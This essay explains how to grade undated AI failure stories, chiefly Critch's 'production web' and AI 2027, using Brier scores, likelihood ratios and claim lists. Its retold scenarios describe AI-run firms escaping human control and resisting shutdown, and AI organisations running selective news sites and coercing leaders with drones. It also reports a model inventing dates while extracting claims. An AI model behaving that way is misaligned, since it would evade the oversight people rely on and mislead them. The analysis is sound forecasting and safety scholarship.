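# How to score AI failure stories that carry no dates or probabilities

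## What failure stories claim and why ordinary forecast scores do not fit them

People who study the dangers of advanced AI often explain them with failure stories, which illustrate how AI could lead to disaster but give no dates or probabilities. The author starts from a world much like the present one, adds a new piece of software, and follows the consequences until people have lost control of their institutions or died out. Some of the best-known failure stories appeared between 2019 and 2021, before chatbots and AI agents came into wide use, so we can now compare them with several years of events. It is hard to do this fairly because forecasters know how to score a prediction such as "a 70% chance of X by June", but their methods mostly don't work on a story without dates or probabilities.

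One such story is the production web, from the AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, automated companies trade with each other and eventually need no human input.

### The production web

In the first version, which Critch labels 1a, AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines planning with natural language processing. Competing tech firms use it to build "management assistant" software, which reads a company's cash flows, workflows, messages and office relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff and even settle conflicts without them, and they automate most of their own jobs.

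The tools spread through nearly every industry and replace managers at various levels, sometimes chief executives. Companies that hold back begin to fall behind, so everyone else feels pressure to adopt. The most automated firms close deals faster and negotiate more inventively. Over time a small economy of trades grows up among such firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, together with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Between them they can operate with no input from any company outside the group, and this is the production web proper. One member then develops an "engineer-assistant", which can write software and upgrade the management tools. Within a few years software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies. (The workers leave with very generous retirement packages. Nobody in the story behaves like a villain.)

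Consumers do well because goods and services become plentiful and very cheap. But each company's objective is an opaque set of parameters that its makers tuned for productive business practice during the early boom, and "maximizing production" describes it only loosely. To avoid waiting for human-run banks, the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Antitrust law gives the courts no grounds to intervene, because it is based on consumer welfare and consumers are thriving.

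People eventually agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the facilities are so well defended, and so involved in meeting everyone's basic needs, that nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer have a reason to keep people content, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually run out.

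Critch told this story to draw attention to what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to play out among many actors regardless of who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one walker, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because people change places during the walk and whoever is in front leads. Critch adds that it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of going than to keep one member away.

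In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes it as a control loop, meaning feedback that returns a system to its course when something pushes it off. Faster producers displace slower ones, including human workers. His other versions change the order in which jobs disappear, what happens to the banks, or how fast events unfold, but they end the same way. He infers that repairing or shutting down a single AI system or company may not prevent the disaster, but that reducing the competitive pressure might.

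Much of what Critch claims is causal, and some of it is counterfactual, such as the claim that if this company had held back, another would have taken its place. News reports can show that a company automated its management, but they can't directly show what would have happened if it had refused. Critch also leaves out dates deliberately. He asks readers not to focus on the technology's speed, and after telling a much faster version of the story, he declines to say how quickly events could really unfold.

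Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had published a second well-known story of the same kind, "What failure looks like", in 2019. In its first half, institutions hand more and more decisions to machine-learning systems that pursue what people can easily measure, such as reported crime rather than actual safety, until human judgement no longer steers society. In its second half, some systems come to seek influence, and a crisis causes many of them to fail at once. This story also describes a process without giving a timetable.

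Christiano later made a prediction that did have a deadline. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted AI progress was on pace for a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months, though the word "potential" leaves room for argument.

### What a Brier score needs

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score that bears his name in 1950, as a way of marking weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

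(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is as bad as possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster makes three predictions in January for the year ahead. She gives 80% to a survey finding that most large firms use AI agents, 60% to a bank letting software approve business loans on its own, and 10% to a listed company appointing software as its chief executive. By 31 December only the first has happened. Her scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. The average is about 0.14, which is better than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% each time, and most of the total comes from the bank prediction.

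Critch's production web story includes the claim that companies that do not heavily automate their decisions begin to fall behind. The claim has no probability p, and if a grader filled in 70%, the score would measure the grader's judgement and not Critch's. The outcome o is a bigger problem. Without a resolution date, an event that has not happened yet may still happen, so the grader can never enter a zero. The grader can only record successes, which is why people complain that such stories are unfalsifiable.

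Forecasters who want their predictions graded therefore write them in a form that can be graded. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field that also makes predictions, describes its formula as "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". Its team graded ten of its own forecasts from the previous year and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Even with this formula, half the verdicts were partial, and the team advises readers to treat those with suspicion.

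A forecast with a deadline can still be ambiguous about what counts as the event. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recalls a January prediction that AIs would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AIs proved a series of theorems, the author judged the prediction clearly wrong, but then looked more closely and found the matter less clear. The failure stories are ambiguous in the same way, and they also lack dates and probabilities.

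### Grading a scenario that has dates

*AI 2027* (2025) is the best-known scenario that does carry dates. It describes the run-up to superhuman AI period by period. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible" because they found most claims about the future too vague. In early 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

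The figure is an average of multipliers. A measure that keeps to the scenario's schedule gets 1, and one that moves half as fast, taking twelve months to reach a milestone the scenario placed six months away, gets 0.5. Seven of the fifteen predictions scored this way concerned compute, the computing power available to AI companies. Averaging all fifteen equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, so that compute, which was mostly on schedule, would not count for nearly half the result. The headline figure comes from this method, which gives between 58% and 66%.

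The scenario's accuracy varied widely from measure to measure. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than the scenario predicted.

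The oddest case is the "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' own model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally displayed, because that curve contained an error. So even here a grader has to decide which forecast to score.

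In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%. Some of the increase may come from changes in method. The AI Futures Project had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and split one estimate of how much AI speeds up research into separate public and internal figures. It also reported that its largest error was on a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI, and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey.

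The speed-up from AI ("uplift") also scored badly for an unusual reason. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explains that the low figure came mostly from lowering their estimate of the initial uplift, and much less from its rate of growth. The lower starting point made progress look behind schedule.

So I would not rely on the difference between 65% and 75%. But the exercise produces a number with a definite meaning, which we can convert into new dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence moves from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

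A pace multiplier compares the time an author allowed for a change with the time it took. Nobody can calculate one for the production web, because Critch allowed no particular time in version 1a. The only duration there that sounds definite is the "few years" in which machines replace the remaining workers, and it starts when the web forms, which he does not date. (His much faster variant counts days and months from the launch of an invented digital currency, which has no date either.) If a survey found that 30% of large firms let software make most of their management decisions, the finding would be striking, but Critch gave no schedule to compare it with.

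### Likelihood ratios

A grader can still compare how well an observation fits the story with how well it fits a rival account, meaning a different explanation or forecast that covers the same period and some of the same events. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the observation if the story is right, divided by its probability if the rival account is right. A ratio above 1 favours the story, and a ratio below 1 favours the rival. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation does not help choose between them, however dramatic it is.

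Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says how far to move:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the rival to the production web is an account in which firms adopt AI widely but as a tool, with human managers and human customers still in charge. A grader starts with odds of 1 to 4 on the production web against this rival, which is a 20% probability if these are the only two possibilities. She then learns that most large firms have bought AI management software, which she would have given a 90% chance under the production web and a 75% chance under the rival. The ratio of these chances is 1.2, so her odds become 1.2 to 4. This counts as a success for the story, but it raises her probability only from 20% to about 23%.

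Suppose instead that she finds heavily automated companies doing most of their trade with each other. She gives that 40% under the production web and 5% under the rival, for a ratio of 8. The odds become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, and her probability rises to 67%. (All of these numbers are invented. In practice, choosing them is where most of the disagreement will be.)

The missing dates matter again here, but they are easier to handle. If she looks for trade among automated companies and does not find it, the ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.95, about 0.63, and her probability drops from 20% to about 14%. A defender of the story may object that the process could take forty years, so she should not have expected to see such trade yet. Perhaps the chance of seeing it by now, even if the story is right, was only 6%. Not finding the trade would then barely lower her probability (0.94 divided by 0.95), but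 finding it would have raised it only slightly (0.06 divided by 0.05, or 1.2). A defender has to decide before looking whether the story should lose little from each quiet year or gain a lot from an early confirmation.

### Two reasons to keep score

People score old predictions for two purposes and tend not to separate them. One purpose is to judge how much foresight the author showed, and so how much weight to give the author's next prediction. Kokotajlo and Lifland used such a judgment as a credential when they introduced AI 2027 on the Effective Altruism Forum with a biography of Daniel Kokotajlo, which noted that his earlier AI predictions "have held up well". The other purpose is to learn whether the world is moving along the path the story describes, and for that the author's skill doesn't matter.

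The purposes require different comparisons. To credit foresight, a grader compares the author's expectations with what informed people expected when the author wrote. To learn about the path, she compares the story with rival accounts that are still plausible today. The same event can support the story in one comparison and be irrelevant in the other.

AI 2027 includes a passage on how companies train a model to follow a written specification of its behaviour. The AI Futures Project graded the passage as true, but added that it was an easy prediction and had already been true at publication. The scenario matches the world on this point, but nobody should get credit for it.

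The 65% is the opposite case. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had called 2027 their most likely year, with medians somewhat later, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* one of them suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. They expected events to move more slowly than in their story. The slower pace in 2025 is therefore evidence about the path, but it doesn't count much against them as forecasters.

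By November 2026, one finding was making the two scores diverge. METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), found that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put that acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. (This is a different quantity from the overall pace score.) Yet even the most aggressive of their own model-based forecasts, made less than three months earlier, had given an acceleration that large by November a probability under 4%. The August forecasts therefore missed badly, but the finding, if it holds, is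 strong evidence for the path the same forecasters had described the year before.

The factor of 1.7 may not hold. It depends on METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that guess. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real-world tasks AI can handle grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 projected.

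The production web splits in the same way. Critch's story assumes software that combines language with planning well enough to run projects and write code. Many informed people doubted in 2021 that such software was close, so a grader might fairly give him some credit for the premise. But the premise is now very weak evidence about the path, because the rival story in which AI remains a tool starts from the same software. Critch also claims that firms which refuse to automate will fall behind. He gets almost no credit for this, since any economist could have said it of a useful technology in 2021, but whether it is actually happening matters a good deal. AI tools could also spread everywhere without giving the firms that adopt them much of an advantage, and then the pressure that drives the whole story would be missing.

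## Breaking a story into claims that can be checked

To compare the production web with a rival account, a grader needs a list of the story's claims, which Critch doesn't supply. One paragraph of his first version contains a forecast about trade between companies, a reason machines replace workers, and a remark about retirement packages. Someone who grades the paragraph as a whole will probably remember whichever part came true.

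### Marking the sentences

She can start by labeling each part of the text as setting, mechanism, link, outcome or incidental detail. The setting is what the story takes as its starting point, such as the publication of the new algorithm. The mechanism is the causal process that drives events, here competitive pressure to automate. Most sentences in the middle of the story are links, which move from one state of affairs to the next, as when managers hand most of their work to the software. The outcome is the end state, in which people cannot stop the companies and can no longer survive. Everything else is incidental detail, which could change without changing the causal claim.

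To find the incidental details, she changes one and checks whether the next step still follows. The new manufacturers could clearly get started without 3D printers. The retirement packages are harder to judge. If the workers left with nothing, the companies would still run without people, but angry former workers might organise years earlier, and the story depends on nobody stopping the companies in time.

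Stories leave some claims unstated. A reader commenting on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* pointed out that almost every version of the story assumes that much of the economy can and does make whatever change is most efficient. This assumption could be wrong, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. It should be listed as part of the claim that companies that do not automate fall behind.

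The grader then rewrites each claim so that a stranger could say what would make it false. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to check predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published ten years earlier. He told them that settling the meaning of words like "most" and "routinely" was perhaps the most important part of their job, and that they should not give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. To test whether a statement predicted anything, they were to ask whether someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.

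Critch's line that regulators "struggle to keep track" of the companies is a poor claim to check, because some regulator is always struggling. A better claim is "Regulators cannot trace how these companies make and pay for their goods." His remark that the software replaces "sometimes even CEOs" is also weak, because a single publicity stunt would satisfy it.

### What Critch holds fixed

Most authors tell a failure story once, so the grader has to guess which details they would be willing to change. Critch published four versions of one story together and explained how they differ.

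In Version 1b, engineering is automated first. The new algorithm writes code from plain-language instructions, and engineers, sometimes including chief technology officers, automate their own jobs. Companies still have to negotiate with customers and suppliers, so some use the coding assistant to build negotiating software. The production web forms before one of its members develops a "manager-assistant", which decides what to build next and instructs the coding assistant.

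The companies in 1a abandon banks for digital currencies, but in 1c some banks automate themselves to handle the faster flow of transactions, and the companies move their business to them. Governments also do more in 1c, demanding detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow or lose importance. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that they could achieve it only through civil war.

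Version 1d moves much faster. A fictional company launches a digital currency and free bargaining software. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that make deals and keep a share of the profits. Five DAOs exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. At the end of the first year, their robots are building 100,000 free houses a day. In the second year, three DAOs begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

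Critch says competitive pressure would lead to the same result whether management or engineering was automated first, and whether automated services replaced the banks or the banks automated themselves. He also says it doesn't matter how or when governments fall behind, as long as they eventually do. So a grader should not mark him wrong if coding tools take over engineers' work before management software takes over managers' work, or if companies still use banks.

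But each variant removes a way for the story to fail. "Software automates most of a manager's or engineer's job" is easier to satisfy than the same claim about managers alone, and more rival accounts would predict it. The grader should use the broad wording, because that is what Critch asserts, and give less credit when it comes true. She should accept only the variants he published, because a defender who says in 2026 that automating lawyers would do just as well is changing the story.

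### The story as Critch retold it in 2023

Critch and Russell (2023) retell the story in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies. They label it "Story 1b", but it is the management-first version, so anyone who cites the versions by number can easily confuse the two.

In this version, the engineer-assistant arrives before the production web forms, whereas in 1a a member of the web develops it. "Within a few years" now refers to when machines could do almost any human job, and employers act on this gradually. This version also omits the switch to digital currencies and the argument that antitrust law offers no help while consumers are thriving. The ending is open. At best, people manage to shut the companies down but suffer decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst, they fight the companies or die out before they can organise.

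Critch and Russell strengthen one claim by having almost every company either automate fully or fail. They also summarise the mechanism and explain that automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they can close deals faster. In 1a, Critch's 2021 version, he wrote that this trade emerges but gave no reason for it.

The retelling appeared in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT, when its authors could already see how capable language models had become. A grader should therefore use the 2021 text to judge Critch's foresight. She can use either text to learn whether the world is on this path, as long as she chooses one before looking at the evidence.

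### Twelve claims

The table lists the claims of version 1a, broadened where 1b and 1c require it. The last column shows where another version drops or changes a claim. "The web" means the production web, and "2023" means the retelling.

| No. | Claim | What would make it false | Changed or missing in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software automates most of a manager's or engineer's job | Five years after software can do most of this work in tests, people still do it themselves | 1d: missing |
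| 2 | The software spreads through nearly every industry | Five years after claim 1 holds in one industry, several large industries still make little use of it | 1d: DAOs deal with most major companies instead |
| 3 | Firms that do not automate fall behind | Once claim 2 holds, firms that automated little do as well as similar firms that automated heavily | 1d: missing; 2023: stronger |
| 4 | Mostly automated firms trade with each other | Many such firms exist, and they trade with each other no more than their size would predict | None |
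| 5 | Together they cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing and need no outside input | Firms in all four sectors automate almost everything, and the group still cannot run without outside suppliers | 1d: only implied |
| 6 | The software improves itself | The web forms, and people still design most upgrades to its software | 1b: only implied |
| 7 | Machines and software replace nearly all the workers at these firms | Five years after claims 5 and 6 both hold, most of the firms still rely on human staff | 1d: missing; 2023: different timing |
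| 8 | Regulators lose track of the firms | The web forms, and regulators can still trace how it makes and pays for its goods | 1c: regulators demand reports first |
| 9 | Boards cannot tell whether the firms serve people or appease them | Directors of fully automated firms can explain the main decisions and identify those that harm people | 1d: missing |
| 10 | The law finds no harm because goods are cheap | A court or agency wins a major case against firms in the web while their prices are low | 1d and 2023: missing |
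| 11 | People object but cannot stop the firms | People agree that the firms are dangerous, then shut them down or regain control | 2023: a shutdown remains possible |
| 12 | Resources that people need run out | The firms operate beyond human control for decades, and farmland, water and air still support people | 2023: extinction is only one ending |

Claim 3 is the mechanism, claims 11 and 12 are the outcome, and the rest are links. The published algorithm isn't on the list because it is part of the setting.

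As the last column shows, version 1d largely does without claims 1 to 3, which are the ones a grader can check soonest. If all three proved false, a defender could therefore switch to 1d, where DAOs take over the economy from outside and no manager has to automate anything first. It is better to treat 1a, 1b and 1c as one story and score 1d separately. The mechanism in 1d is the same, because the DAOs still compete to produce and trade faster, but too many links differ for one score to cover both stories.

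### Replacing "someday" and "within a few years"

Critch's first version begins with "Someday", but a later story he co-wrote gives dates. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a world in which language models handle business correspondence as standard in many sectors by 2026, humanoid robots become commonplace from 2027, and fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. A grader can score those statements almost as written. But she cannot apply the dates to the production web, because the events differ. Robots in the later story gain legal rights and political power, which the production web does not require.

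A grader can test an undated story by the order of its events. In 1a, people agree that the companies are dangerous only after the facilities have become too well defended, and too necessary, to shut down. If people instead agree while a shutdown is still possible, and then carry it out, the story is wrong on its most important point. A grader has no reason to test the order of the engineer-assistant and the production web, because Critch reversed it in 2023 and so treats it as optional.

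The grader treats "within a few years" as a conditional deadline, a time limit that starts only when an earlier step of the story has happened. In 1a the phrase comes just after a member of the web has built the engineer-assistant, so claim 7 is roughly that once the web exists and its software can upgrade itself, most of its companies will have replaced their workers within five years. Five is the grader's reading of "a few", and she has to settle on it before she looks at any evidence. Claim 7 is neither right nor wrong until both conditions hold. If most of the companies still depend on human staff five years after that, the claim has failed.

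Critch and Tsimerman themselves set one deadline relative to an event, writing that most of the remaining people die "within a few years of the global abandonment of agriculture". The starting event is less clear in the production web story, because nobody will announce that the web has formed and a defender can always say that it hasn't quite formed yet. The starting event therefore needs to be defined as exactly as the deadline.

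Critch gives no time limit for claims 1 and 2, so the grader chose the five-year deadline in those rows herself. If either claim has not come true by then, the reason may be her choice of deadline rather than an error by Critch.

### Lumping and splitting

The grader also chooses the number of claims, and that choice can change a score more than the evidence does. Suppose claims 1 to 3 have come true and nothing else has. The story scores 3 out of 12, or 25%. With the same evidence, it scores 1 out of 10, or 10%, if she merges the first three claims into "companies automate", and 12 out of 21, or 57%, if she splits claim 2 into ten separate industries.

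This happened to Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009. Armstrong divided them into 172 statements, while Kurzweil's own counts were 108 and 147. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded a five-sentence forecast about intelligent assistants as a single "partially correct" prediction, though it included a poll on the preferred sex of their personalities and a growing demand for personality designers. He also graded one short sentence, which said that China had become a powerful economic player, as a separate "correct" prediction. Grading the five sentences about assistants separately would probably have produced several misses.

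Readers of Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* argued about whether two linked statements were one prediction or two. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer grader marked the first statement false and the second true, then asked why they counted as two predictions when the word "though" joined them.

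Another reader answered that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, so each should be scored separately. "A, because B" would be different, since if B turned out false, there would be nothing left to evaluate in the claim that B leads to A. A third reader thought the remark about local roads only clarified the first prediction and added almost no information. In a further reply, a reader argued that intelligent roads were the much more ambitious half, and that the combined statement should earn as many points as its two parts added together.

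They were all trying to repair a percentage, which gives every item the same weight. Likelihood ratios handle the case better. For two statements,

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B, given A

The same rule applies if A turns out false. Suppose Kurzweil's account gave a 30% chance that intelligent roads would fail to appear, and a more cautious rival gave 90%. Their absence then has a ratio of one third. Once we know that there are no intelligent roads, both accounts make conventional local roads almost certain, so the second ratio is about 1. The product is one third whether the grader counts one prediction or two. By simple counting, Kurzweil gets 50% if she splits the sentence and 0% if she requires both halves to be true. (The probabilities are invented.)

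The words "given A" matter most in a story told as a chain. One of Armstrong's readers imagined four statements, the last three depending on the first. The forecaster may count four successes if the first is right, but can call the whole block a single mistake if it is wrong. Another reader imagined a thousand forecasts of computer performance, one for each consecutive minute, which would nearly all succeed or fail together. The production web has the same structure, since claims 5 to 12 mean little unless automated companies trade with each other first. The whole story is also much less likely than its parts. If each of the twelve claims had a 90% chance once the earlier ones had come true, the chance of all twelve would be 0.9¹², or about 28%.

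In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) tested how finely to split text for automatic fact-checking. They took sentences that people had already divided into single facts, then merged those facts and split them further to make six levels of detail. A compound claim counted as true only if all its parts were true. The language models that checked the claims did best at different levels, and one was most confident when each claim contained two facts. Splitting below single facts produced near-empty statements such as "String exists". When they trained a small program to choose the level for each checker, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

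Lumping claims together causes a different error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a multipart claim was not split, the model tended to accept it on evidence for only some of its parts. Human graders may not behave like these models, but they could make a similar mistake by treating a headline about "autonomous companies" as evidence for the whole production web story.

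A workable rule for the production web is to combine conditions into one claim when the next step requires all of them. Claim 5 combines four sectors and self-sufficiency in a single row because a group of companies that lacks electricity still depends on outsiders, who could shut it down. Claims 1 and 2 are separate because software could transform management in banking without ever reaching construction.

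### Letting a language model draw up the list

A language model can also extract the claims, which is tempting when the story is long. Jonny Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, tested this on Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story, which has a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. Spicer first read the sections for 2022 to 2024 himself and noted anything he could reasonably call a meaningful prediction. He then gave the text to OpenAI's o3-mini in pieces of up to about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), keeping paragraphs whole. The model listed the predictions it found, then received the text again with its list and looked for more.

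Spicer recorded 33 predictions and the model 29, of which he judged 23 valid. Two of the model's finds were ones he had missed. One was an implied claim about 2022 that sat in the section for 2024, and the other was in an aside that actually contained the words "I predict". If both are among the 23, the model recovered about 21 of his 33. (His own count is a little uncertain, since the yearly totals in his results table add up to 35.)

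The model made three kinds of error. It merged claims, combining the size, cost and training time of the largest models into one prediction. It omitted others, including the statement that AIs would not deceive people in clever ways and so would give no obvious warning. It also invented dates. Kokotajlo wrote in the section for 2024 that the Chinese government was privately bringing forward its timetable for annexing Taiwan, but the model turned this into a prediction for 2030. It later graded a 2030 prediction as though that year had already passed.

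Newer models probably miss less than o3-mini, a small model from early 2025. But Kokotajlo's story was also easy to break into claims because it was already sorted by year, and Spicer notes that he had not tried the method on less explicit writing. Critch's production web story has almost no dates, so an invented one would do more damage there. A grader who uses a model should make her own list first, ask the model what she missed, and check every claim against the sentence it came from. She should delete any year that Critch did not write.

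## Sorting claims by when they can be tested

A grader first sorts the twelve claims by when anyone could test them. She could start checking some this week. Others describe a world that does not exist yet, and the last describes a world without people, so no one would be left to check it. If she marked them all "not yet", a claim that has had ten years to come true would look the same as one that could not have come true yet.

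### Four classes

A claim is testable now if the scorer can already collect evidence that would raise or lower its probability. It is testable on a condition if that evidence can exist only after an earlier step in the story, and the scorer can name that step. It is late-stage if nobody can test it until most of the story has happened. It is untestable from inside if nobody living through the story could record that it came true.

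| Class | Claim | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Testable now | 1. Software automates most of a manager's or engineer's job | Nothing |
| Testable on a condition | 2. The software spreads through nearly every industry | Claim 1 holds in one industry |
| | 3. Firms that do not automate fall behind | Claim 2 holds |
| | 4. Mostly automated firms trade with each other | Many such firms exist |
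| | 5. Together they need no outside input | Firms in all four sectors automate almost everything |
| Late-stage | 6. The software improves itself | The web forms |
| | 7. Machines replace nearly all the workers | Claims 5 and 6 hold |
| | 8. Regulators lose track | The web forms |
| | 9. Boards cannot tell whom the firms serve | The web's firms become fully automated |
| | 10. The law finds no harm | The web forms and its goods are cheap |
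| | 11. People cannot stop the firms | People agree that the firms are dangerous |
| Untestable from inside | 12. Resources that people need run out | The firms escape human control |

Only one claim is in the first class. The countdown to claim 1's deadline starts when software can do most of the work in tests. AI systems already take such tests, so she can look up whether it has started. Claims can move out of the other classes. As soon as claim 1 holds in one industry, claim 2 becomes testable too.

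The line between conditional and late-stage claims is a matter of judgement, but the formation of the production web is a reasonable place to draw it. Although this is only the fifth of twelve claims, by then a group of companies can build almost anything without outside help. Most of the economic change in the story is over, and the remaining claims are mainly about people losing control. A warning that nobody can confirm until then has lost most of its practical value.

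Claim 12 can be marked false but never true, the reverse of most undated claims. If the companies operate beyond human control for decades and people are still eating and breathing, those people can mark it false. If the story ends as Critch tells it, people may watch farmland and water disappear for a while, but nobody will be left to mark the claim true.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* also contains a much shorter story, the "flash war". Two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons and set them to retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they act on the machine's false report. A grader could check whether countries are building such systems, but she would then have nothing to check until the war itself. By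 contrast, the production web has ten claims between its first and last.

### Why the important claims come late

The production web shares its early steps with the rival account in which AI remains a tool, so a grader who tests those steps learns little about which account is right. She has to wait until the two diverge, and how long that takes depends on the rival. The tool account diverges at about claim 4, because it gives no reason to expect automated companies to favour each other as trading partners. Another rival might match Critch's story through claim 10 and differ only in that governments can still close the companies down, so no test before claim 11 would separate the two.

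In the production web story, life also gets better first. People get cheap goods in version 1a. In version 1d they also get free food from robotic farms, and many homeowners receive cars and yachts, which discourages them from supporting regulation. The DAOs also broker a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, partly by sending armed drones to pressure some of the leaders. Satisfied customers are therefore not evidence for or against Critch's story, since people who expect AI to go well predict them too. Higher prices and worse service in heavily automated industries would count against version 1a, because its companies placate the public and the courts with cheap goods.

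In version 1d, DAOs run anonymous news sites and choose articles that make the new economy look good. Hardly anyone outside government agencies and executive circles notices how much of the economy the DAOs influence. A grader in that story who relied on news reports would be using evidence the DAOs had selected.

Extinction also removes anyone who could score the prediction. Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but anyone able to check the record was bound to find that, so the record is a poor guide to whether the next prediction will fail. This problem applies only to endings that kill everyone. In the better ending of the 2023 retelling, the survivors could score the story.

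### How to count silence

Suppose a grader looks for automated companies that favour each other as trading partners and finds none. If hardly any companies are mostly automated yet, the production web story and its rivals all predict this result, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The result becomes evidence against the production web only once many companies are mostly automated.

From then on, she needs to know how soon the story leads her to expect the trade. Critch gives no figure, so she has to choose one. Say she picks a median wait of three years, which means an even chance that the trade appears within three years of the condition being true. The simplest further assumption is a constant hazard: as long as the trade has not appeared, its chance of appearing in the next year stays the same, here about 21%. The probability of seeing nothing then halves every three years:

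P(no event after t years) = 0.5^(t/3)

If the story is true, the probability of seeing no such trade in six years is 0.25. Under a rival that predicts no such trade, the probability is 1, so the likelihood ratio is 0.25 and the odds on the story fall to a quarter of what they were. If she began at odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, she is now at 1 to 16, or about 6%.

Few rivals are that definite. A rival that allows the same trade to develop slowly, with a median wait of twelve years, gives six quiet years a probability of 0.71, so the story's odds against it fall by a factor of 2.8. Her choice of median for the story matters even more. If she had chosen ten years instead of three, the story would have given six quiet years a probability of 0.66 and lost very little. She therefore has to write the median into the frozen claim list, the dated list of claims and grading rules that she fixes before gathering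 evidence.

A constant hazard poorly describes anything that takes time to build. Suppose the companies need two years to set up their systems, and the trade then has an even chance of appearing each year. The median is still three years, but two years without the trade are now no evidence against the story, while six years without it have a probability of only 0.06.

She may also be unsure whether the condition holds. If she is 60% confident that it has held for the full six years, and otherwise thinks it has not held at all, the probability of silence under the story is

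0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55

and the odds fall by a little under half. This will be a common situation with the production web, because "mostly automated" has no sharp boundary.

Claims 5 to 12 all depend on trade among automated companies. If that trade is absent, its absence also explains why the events in those claims haven't happened, so she should lower the odds only once. If claim 1 fails by its own deadline, the story has gone wrong at its first step, even if nobody ever gets to test the other eleven claims. A defender can't save the story by saying that those claims remain untested.

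### The World3 model and its data

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller, is a well-documented case of a warning that matched the data for decades before anyone could test its ending. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, using a computer model called World3. The model links population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources through feedback loops, and it runs from 1900 to 2100. The team wanted to see how the system tended to behave under different assumptions, and did not offer its graphs as forecasts for particular years. With business as usual, the system grew too far and then collapsed.

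Every scenario in *The Limits to Growth* still showed a growing economy in 2000, and the business-as-usual scenario put the collapse around the middle of the 21st century. Many critics dismissed the book because no collapse had come by 2000, which was too early to test that claim. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, Turner (2008) found this mistake in journals, textbooks and a United Nations report.

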